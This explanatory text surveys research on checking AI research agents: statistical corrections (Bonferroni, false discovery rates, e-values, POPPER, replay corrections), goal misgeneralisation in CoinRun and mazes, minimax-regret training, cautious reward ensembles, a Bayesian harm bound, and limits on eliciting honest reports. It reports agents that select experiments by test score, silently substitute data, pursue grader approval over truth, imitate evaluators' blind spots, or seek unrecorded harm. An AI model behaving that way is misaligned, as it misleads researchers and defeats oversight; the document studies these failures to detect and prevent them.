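Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a machine-learning task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task, deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered results.

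| Pitfall | How the researchers tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | They offered 20 data sets without revealing their difficulty, and showed the best known score on each. | 47% of the choices in The AI Scientist v2's plans were from the easiest group, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. |
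| Using test data in training | They flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels, so scores well above 80 or 70% would be suspicious. | Neither system peeked, but both sometimes used a subset of the data or made up their own, which allowed scores of up to 100%. |
| Reporting the flattering measure | They defined two equally valid measures and corrupted the test labels so that one looked worse. | They found no deliberate misuse, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. |
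| Selecting results by test score | They reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments and left the training and validation scores alone. | The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from zero. |

The last pitfall is an automated form of the optimizer's curse, because a system that selects experiments by their test scores will report inflated scores. Agent Laboratory had a milder form of this fault, and the rate at which it chose the worst candidate rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Developers could prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has made its choice. Both systems date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current systems, but the tests are easy to reuse.

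A reader of the finished paper has little chance of noticing these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit projects, half of which contained a given pitfall. Its accuracy was 51 per cent with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it also had the logs and code. Even then it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the projects without the pitfall.

### Fresh data, complete logs and false discovery rates

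Fresh data is the simplest remedy because it works however the agent searched. The chemist can choose a mutation using her first measurements, measure it again, and report only the new result. If she can't measure more, she can let an agent explore half of the data and then run its chosen analysis once on the other half. Halving the data makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. If the agent sees a disappointing result and tries again, the second half becomes part of the search.

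When the data are too scarce to split, anyone checking a result needs a complete log of the analyses. The log shows whether the result is the best of three or the best of 300, though it doesn't correct for that selection. Human analysts rarely record everything they try, but software can record every run an agent makes.

A researcher who has logged 100 tests could divide the 5 per cent level by 100 and accept only p-values below 0.0005. This Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5 per cent, which suits a result that will justify an expensive trial. It is too strict for a screen, where a few false leads are acceptable if most are real.

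A researcher screening many candidates can control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those she reports. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. She chooses the rate q she will accept, sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/n. She then reports the findings with the k smallest p-values.

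Suppose q is 10 per cent and n is 100, so the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. Her smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0009, 0.0025, 0.0038 and 0.012. The first four are within their limits, but the fifth is above 0.005. If no later p-value meets its limit either, she reports four mutations. Bonferroni at the 5 per cent level would have kept only the first.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. It also requires that the list of tests not depend on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often apply such corrections to their own work, but that this doesn't make the work valid, because the agents choose which tests to count after looking at the data.

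### E-values

A research agent usually runs one test, looks at the result and then decides whether to run another. Ordinary p-values don't allow for this. If the agent tests at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data, and stops at the first significant result, its false positive rate is about 14 per cent.

E-values do allow it. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. The gambler's money in a conformal martingale is one example, because the bets are fair when the cases are exchangeable. If each new e-value averages at most 1 under the null whatever the earlier results were, the product of the e-values is also an e-value.

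Suppose a chemist runs four independent tests of whether a mutation has any effect and gets e-values of 4, 0.5, 3 and 4. The running product is 4, then 2, then 6, then 24. At a 5 per cent error rate, the chemist can reject the null hypothesis of no effect once the product reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which happens after the fourth test.

She didn't have to plan on four tests. Under the null hypothesis, choosing when to stop can't raise the product's average above 1, just as a gambler can't profit on average from fair bets by choosing when to go home. Suppose she always stops as soon as the product reaches 20. If that happened more than 5 per cent of the time, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, which is impossible. The 5 per cent limit therefore holds however many tests she runs, and she can continue after a disappointing one.

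She does have to count every test. If she left out the 0.5, the product would double to 48, and the limit of 20 would no longer guarantee a 5 per cent error rate. E-values are therefore most useful with a complete log, when tests arrive one at a time and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, applied e-values to tests run by agents. In their system, POPPER, one language-model agent designs a test of some consequence of a hypothesis, and another carries it out and returns a p-value. The system converts this to an e-value with the formula

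e = κ p^(κ−1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.05 then gives only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. This is the price of being able to stop at any time.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first test had a p-value of 1, which gives an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, which is consistent with giving the third test an e-value of 0.5.

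Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, POPPER's chance of validating a false hypothesis is at most the rate the user chooses. They report that POPPER controlled this error in six fields, including biology and economics, and detected a much larger share of the true hypotheses than existing methods did. It performed about as well as nine PhD-level biostatisticians and computational biologists, in about a tenth of the time.

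The assumption most likely to fail is that if the main hypothesis is false, the null hypothesis of every test is true. POPPER has a language model check each test's relevance, but the ZAP70 example shows how a test that looks reasonable can pass this check and still violate the assumption. The second test asked whether ZAP70's activity correlates with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues. T cells, a type of immune cell, use both, so tissues with more T cells could show a correlation even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. Without that test, the product would have been about 5.8.

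The theorem also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. That is doubtful for a public database, since a model trained on papers about it may have learned which tests will succeed.

### Replaying the agent

E-values have to be in place from the start. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for an agent that has already searched the data and chosen an analysis:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, for example a tenth of the cases each.
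2. Run the chosen analysis on each one, and separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, from the rest.
3. Restart the agent with its original prompt on some subsamples of each kind, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

If p is the reported p-value, and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of favourable and other subsamples on which the agent makes the same choice, then

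corrected p = p a₁ / (p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03, and chooses the same analysis on 60 per cent of favourable subsamples and 20 per cent of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent chose the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5 per cent. It also detected selection that an agent had tried to avoid. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly restrained its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

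The method needs many runs. The researchers' tests on data from published experiments used 240 replays per analysis, which would cost about $400 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues report. It also requires an agent that makes the same choice fairly often, so it doesn't suit a request to "find something interesting". The prompt must not depend on the data, so the method doesn't work if a scientist keeps revising the prompt after seeing results. A pattern that guides the agent's choice in 2,000 cases may not show up in 200, and the correction could then be too small. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately, but the systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes failed to mention that they had replaced the data.

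Miao and colleagues propose a different check, the m-value, which is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimated it for the immigration question from 4,392 analyses by agents with opposing and neutral personas, at a total cost of about $100. Of the results human teams reported, 13.5 per cent were in the most extreme 5 per cent of the distribution of the agents' results. This suggests selective reporting, although about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

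Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the m-value depends on which personas the researcher includes, and that a typical result may be false. If most analysts would make the same mistake, the mistaken result will have an unremarkable m-value. The m-value is useful for judging whether a published result depends on unusual choices, while the replay correction is for deciding whether an agent's own result is significant.

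### Biased data and irrelevant tests

None of these methods corrects a systematic error in the data. Suppose the chemist measures the original enzyme on an accurate instrument and all 100 mutants on one that reads 1 °C too high. Every mutant looks more stable. With enough repeats, false discovery control will accept all 100, and the e-values will grow without limit. Fresh data from the same two instruments will contain the same error, so she needs to measure the original and the mutants on a single instrument.

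Published results are biased in a similar way if journals prefer positive findings. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, warns that AI scientist systems inherit this bias from the literature they read. He cites figures from psychology, where about 92 per cent of hypotheses in the literature appear successful, but only about 36 per cent of 100 studies replicated in one project. His claim that an AI pipeline roughly doubles the distortion is only illustrative, because he chose the multipliers behind it for their plausibility.

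If journals publish only studies with p-values below 0.05, every published study has an e-value of at least 2.2 by POPPER's formula with κ = 0.5. The e-values from four published studies of an effect that doesn't exist would then always multiply to at least 25, above the limit of 20. An agent that gathers its evidence from papers could therefore validate a false hypothesis even if it calculated everything correctly.

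Irrelevant tests are just as hard to correct, because a small p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that the agent tested. Strong evidence that a mutation stabilises an enzyme in a test tube is weak evidence that it does so inside a cell. Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis of existing data tends to add plausible explanations, whereas a well-designed experiment eliminates them. They would treat an agent's conclusions in empirical science as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. This is a strict rule for fields such as climate science, where many experiments are impossible, but researchers can still look for new observations that would distinguish between the competing explanations.

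## When the learned goal is wrong

The methods so far check an agent's claims against data, but an agent with a wrong goal may make no false claims. In the earlier example, a research agent learned to seek acceptance by expert graders instead of true results. Its forecasts of which reports the graders would accept could be perfectly calibrated, and its prediction intervals for the graders' scores could have exactly the stated coverage.

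Statistics might still help reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in small video games, where they know which goal they intended and can see where the agent goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. They earned reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training.

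When the coin was then moved to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Other wrong goals were harder to remove. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large region.

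They also tested whether statistics can recognise this kind of failure from behaviour. In a small grid world, they calculated how probable each path would be for an agent pursuing some goal and for a program with no goal. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that an agent was pursuing a goal, both when it went to the place where its goal used to be and when it went to the right place. For an agent that got stuck, the probability was 7 per cent. The calculation can distinguish competence from incompetence, but a developer still has to compare the goal an agent seems to have with the intended one.

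These agents have an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were a poor guide to the agent's goal. The critic gave its highest values next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A developer who relied on the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and predicted its behaviour wrongly.

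### Predicting the goal from the training

Predicting an agent's goal before using it somewhere new would be more useful. Brown and Young tried this with 298 agents trained to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one stage of training and others had two, with a different object in each. The researchers then had every agent choose between the objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal.

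The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to fit a score for each object. The scores then predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and early goals persisted. An agent trained to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. An early goal could also make a later one harder to learn. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value redness more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The agent already earned the reward by pursuing red objects, so it had less need to learn the shape.

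Brown and Young's prediction method gives each colour and shape a value and adds the two to get an object's value v. The probability that the agent reaches object a before object b is

P(a) = exp(vₐ) / (exp(vₐ) + exp(v_b) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Suppose an agent trained on red crosses values crosses at 2, red at 0.5, blue at −1 and rings at −0.5. A blue cross is then worth 1 and a red ring 0. The agent should reach the blue cross first 58 per cent of the time, the red ring 21 per cent and neither 21 per cent.

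The method estimates these values by simulating how each stage of an agent's training would have changed them, using 57 settings shared by all the agents, rather than by fitting them to the agent's choices. On training histories left out of the fitting, its average error was 0.153, on a scale where perfect prediction scores 0 and giving all three outcomes equal probability scores 0.368. Values fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.092. On the data used for fitting, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of clear cases.

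A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted those with two stages fairly well (0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities). This is the most encouraging result because developers would want to predict a training stage's effect before running it.

The task was much easier than predicting a research agent's goal, though. Brown and Young knew that colour and shape were the features that mattered, and they could train hundreds of small networks of one design. A research agent might have learned to value truth, statistical significance, agreement with textbooks or something that nobody has thought to list. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, so the study doesn't directly measure how much the goal varies when the same training is repeated.

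### Agents that ask for help

Even if developers can't predict the goal an agent will learn, the agent might still ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the right, and an expert agent on levels where the coin was placed randomly. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at any step it could let the expert choose its move. The researchers compared ways of deciding when to ask by measuring how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help on a given share of steps.

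Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next move to decide when it should ask for help. For example, the agent could ask whenever its most likely move had a lower probability than in 80 per cent of training steps. All five did better than never asking, even when the agent rarely asked. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin.

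The delay makes sense if the agent's goal is to go right. Such an agent still has a clear best move when the coin is in the middle of the level, so it becomes uncertain only when it can't go any further. Its uncertainty is about how to reach the goal it has, so it can be low even when that goal is wrong.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an out-of-distribution detector, applying it to either the raw picture or the features in the agent's last hidden layer. The detector worked better than the move-based methods, and the improvement was clear when it used the agent's features. However, asking for help at random steps also beat the move-based methods and did about as well as the detector. Random requests probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

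To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the test levels, which developers usually can't do. Both did far better than any other method. The controller that was given the picture asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that was given only the agent's features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without, because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

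Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that uses only this state can react to a misplaced coin, however well a developer tunes it. The agent had no reason to learn about the coin, since going right always led to the reward. (The image classifier whose features mixed up dogs and cats had the same problem.)

"At all" may be too strong. The researchers examined only the last hidden layer, and they inferred what it lacked from a controller's behaviour rather than training a classifier to find the coin from the layer's features. In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues' agents also missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Still, the features were clearly of little use for noticing the change that mattered.

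*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that did go back for the coin. It kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, using what it already knew about which situations had given rewards in training. This suggests that experience without reward information can help an agent discover that two goals no longer coincide, provided that it can practise in the new setting before its mistakes matter.

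The success of random requests is the most practical finding for someone supervising a research agent. An agent that has learned to seek acceptance may not ask for help when it finds a persuasive but false analysis. A supervisor who checks randomly chosen steps, including early ones such as the plan, may catch problems that the agent never flags. This works only if the supervisor can tell a good step from a bad one, as the expert in CoinRun could.

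### Training for the worst regret

Developers who control the training can instead look for situations where the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why these situations need extra weight in training when they are rare.

Suppose 99 per cent of levels have the coin on the right, and a perfect player would score 1 on every level. An agent that always moves right scores 1 on those levels and 0 on the rest. An agent that gets the coin has a slightly harder task and scores 0.98 on every level. Regret is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score.

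| Learned goal | Score, coin at right | Score, coin elsewhere | Average score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Get the coin | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Ordinary training maximises the average score, so in this example it favours going right. Minimax regret chooses the agent whose largest regret is smallest, so it favours getting the coin. The two agents' average scores are equal when 2 per cent of levels distinguish between the two goals. Above that, ordinary training would also favour getting the coin.

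Maximising the worst score would not work as well. If one level is impossible, every agent's worst score is 0, so agents can't be ranked by their worst scores. An impossible level adds no regret, because the best possible score on it is also 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training never finds a perfect agent, so they suppose that it stops somewhere within a small distance ε of the best result. If the share of telling levels is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough under the average. Under minimax regret, any agent that counts as good enough scores within ε of the best possible in use, whatever the mix of levels. (This version assumes that the agent can see the whole level. Otherwise the bound has to allow for the regret that no agent could avoid.)

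In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary gives it more levels with the coin in an unusual place. The paper tests two such methods on three maze tasks. The simpler one, PLR, can only replay levels from the developers' level generator. ACCEL also slightly edits levels to create similar ones.

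In two of the tasks, ordinary training produced the intended goal only when about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the proxy. The third task needed about 1 per cent, and 2 per cent had been enough in CoinRun. In one of the harder tasks, where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent. The best version of ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

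That version used an algorithm that calculated the best possible score on each maze exactly. Nobody has such an algorithm for most real tasks. The practical version estimates regret by taking the highest score that any attempt has earned on a level and subtracting the agent's current average. If no attempt has succeeded, the estimate is zero, just as it would be for an impossible level. This probably explains why the practical version of ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the task with keys and chests, where an agent was unlikely to score well by chance on the levels that would expose a wrong goal.

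The method also needs telling levels in training. An adversary that only replays levels can't find one with a misplaced coin if training contains none. Without any telling levels to start from, ACCEL could succeed only when its edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that developers without access to telling levels may need another approach, such as letting the agent ask for help.

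The reward on those levels also has to be correct. Suppose graders accept a false but polished analysis and reject a true but untidy one. An honest agent then has high regret according to the graders' scores, so the adversary would choose more of these cases, and training on them would teach the agent not to be honest. Developers of a research agent could avoid this by using simulated data with a known answer and rewarding the agent for finding that answer, whatever the graders think of its report.

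### Caution over rival goals

When developers can't settle which goal is right, they can make an agent act cautiously across several possible goals. One way is to use an ensemble of reward models, each trained to predict how people would rate the agent's work. An agent trained against a single reward model tends to produce work that the model overrates. The predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

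Suppose three reward models give one report scores of 7, 7 and 7, and another 9, 9 and 4. The second has the higher average, but a cautious agent that goes by the lowest score would choose the first. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same errors. If all three models overrate long reports, a long, bad report can score 9, 9 and 9. The models in these experiments are now old, but any ensemble has this weakness when its members share a mistake.

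### A bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar caution to theories about the world. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. If decisions are made by majority vote, the member who correctly predicts a disaster can be outvoted. If everyone defers to the most worried member, the committee will be safe but may reject almost everything. The paper's rule falls between these two by accounting for how plausible each theory is.

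The rule multiplies each theory's probability given the data by the chance of harm that theory predicts. It then finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted chance of harm as the estimated upper limit on the risk. Suppose a research agent proposes an untested reaction, and the harm is the vessel bursting.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
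|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction gives off little heat | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| It gives off a lot of heat | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| It speeds up out of control | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the limit is 20 per cent. The average over the three theories is 10.2 per cent. A laboratory that accepts risks of up to 15 per cent could therefore run the reaction if it used the average, but not if it used the rule.

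Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit is eventually correct if the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero and the data are independent draws from one distribution. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable. From then on, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does, so the limit can't be too low.

The word "eventually" matters because the limit can be badly wrong until the agent has enough data. If the third theory is true, the real risk is 90 per cent, but the limit is 20 per cent. Suppose the agent runs a small test, and the result is three times as likely under the third theory as under either of the others. The third theory's probability rises to 13.6 per cent and its product becomes the largest, so the limit jumps to 90 per cent. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so the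 agent can't use it to tell whether it has enough.

A research agent that chooses its own experiments doesn't produce independent draws either. The paper has separate bounds for dependent data, but they hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally makes them looser.

The guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list. With independent data, belief then concentrates on the listed theories whose predictions for the data are closest to the truth. Suppose an impurity makes the vessel burst half the time, but only in large batches, and all the data come from small batches, where the reaction gives off little heat. More data would make the first theory almost certain and lower the limit to 1 per cent, even though the real risk for a large batch is 50 per cent.

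Adding the impurity theory to the list would help, even though small batches can't distinguish it from the first theory. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that all the theories make different predictions for the data. But the rule would still choose the impurity theory as long as it was more than a fiftieth as probable as the first theory, since its predicted risk is 50 times as high. The limit would then be 50 per cent until somebody tested a large batch. The rule therefore helps only with dangers that someone has thought to include in the list.

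The bound could form part of Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. Scientist AI would develop theories to explain data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true, without pursuing goals in the world. It could then serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm from another system's proposed actions and blocking those that are too risky.

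Building such a guardrail would require solving problems that the 2024 paper leaves open. Calculating the probabilities of all plausible theories takes far too much computation in most real cases, so developers would have to approximate them. They would also need data about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent might look for situations in which harm occurs but is recorded as absent.

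### When correct labels leave the goal open

A guardrail also has to report its estimates honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study whether developers can train a system to do this by rewarding correct answers. They say their results apply to systems like Scientist AI as well as agents.

An answer counts as honest here if it is the one the system itself considers most likely. Rewarding true answers seems a good way to get honest ones, because a system maximises that reward by giving its best guess. However, developers can reward only what they can check.

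Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. One system learns to report whether the code is correct. Another learns to predict what the engineer would say. Both match all 1,000 labels. Developers then test them on 100 faulty programs with bugs so subtle that the engineer would label 90 of the programs correct. The first system calls all 100 faulty, while the second calls those 90 correct.

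Friedl and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever three conditions hold:

1. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.
2. The reward depends on the evaluator's best guess.
3. The training method has no preference among systems that do equally well in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest system. Adding correct labels of the same kind would not help, because both systems agree with all of them.

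A second theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict. If the engineer always misses a bug that appears in 30 of the 1,000 programs, the honest system scores 970 and the imitator still scores 1,000. Training then favours the imitator, and any system capable of the best possible score will imitate the engineer. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system can't predict them.

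The theorems rest on several simplifications. The systems are ideally capable, meaning they choose the best policy under every distribution shift. They and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of them. The systems are never wrong about what they observe. The second theorem also assumes that an answer affects only the reward, not the world it describes.

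The third condition is the most important one to question, because real training methods do have preferences. In the mazes, for example, agents learned about shape more readily than colour. Honesty might be easier to learn than a detailed model of an engineer's blind spots, in which case training would often produce it, but it might also be harder. The first theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

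Developers could try to make a network more likely to learn the intended goal by using information from inside it as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues propose interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network represents internally, as a possible source of feedback. The CoinRun results suggest this may be difficult, because the critic and the actor seemed to have different goals and the agent's features contained little information about the coin.

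Another option is to make hidden facts checkable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in 1846. A chemist could similarly ask the agent and the graders whether each of a set of enzymes survives at 70 °C, before anyone has measured them at that temperature, and then run the measurements. Where the graders are wrong, an honest agent and one that imitates them should give different answers, so these cases can distinguish the two agents in a way that ordinary grading can't. She could use some of the cases for training, with the measurement as the reward, and keep the rest for testing. For questions that no one can settle by measurement, such as the effects of a drug 30 years from now, she would still have to rely on the agent generalising from the cases she could check.
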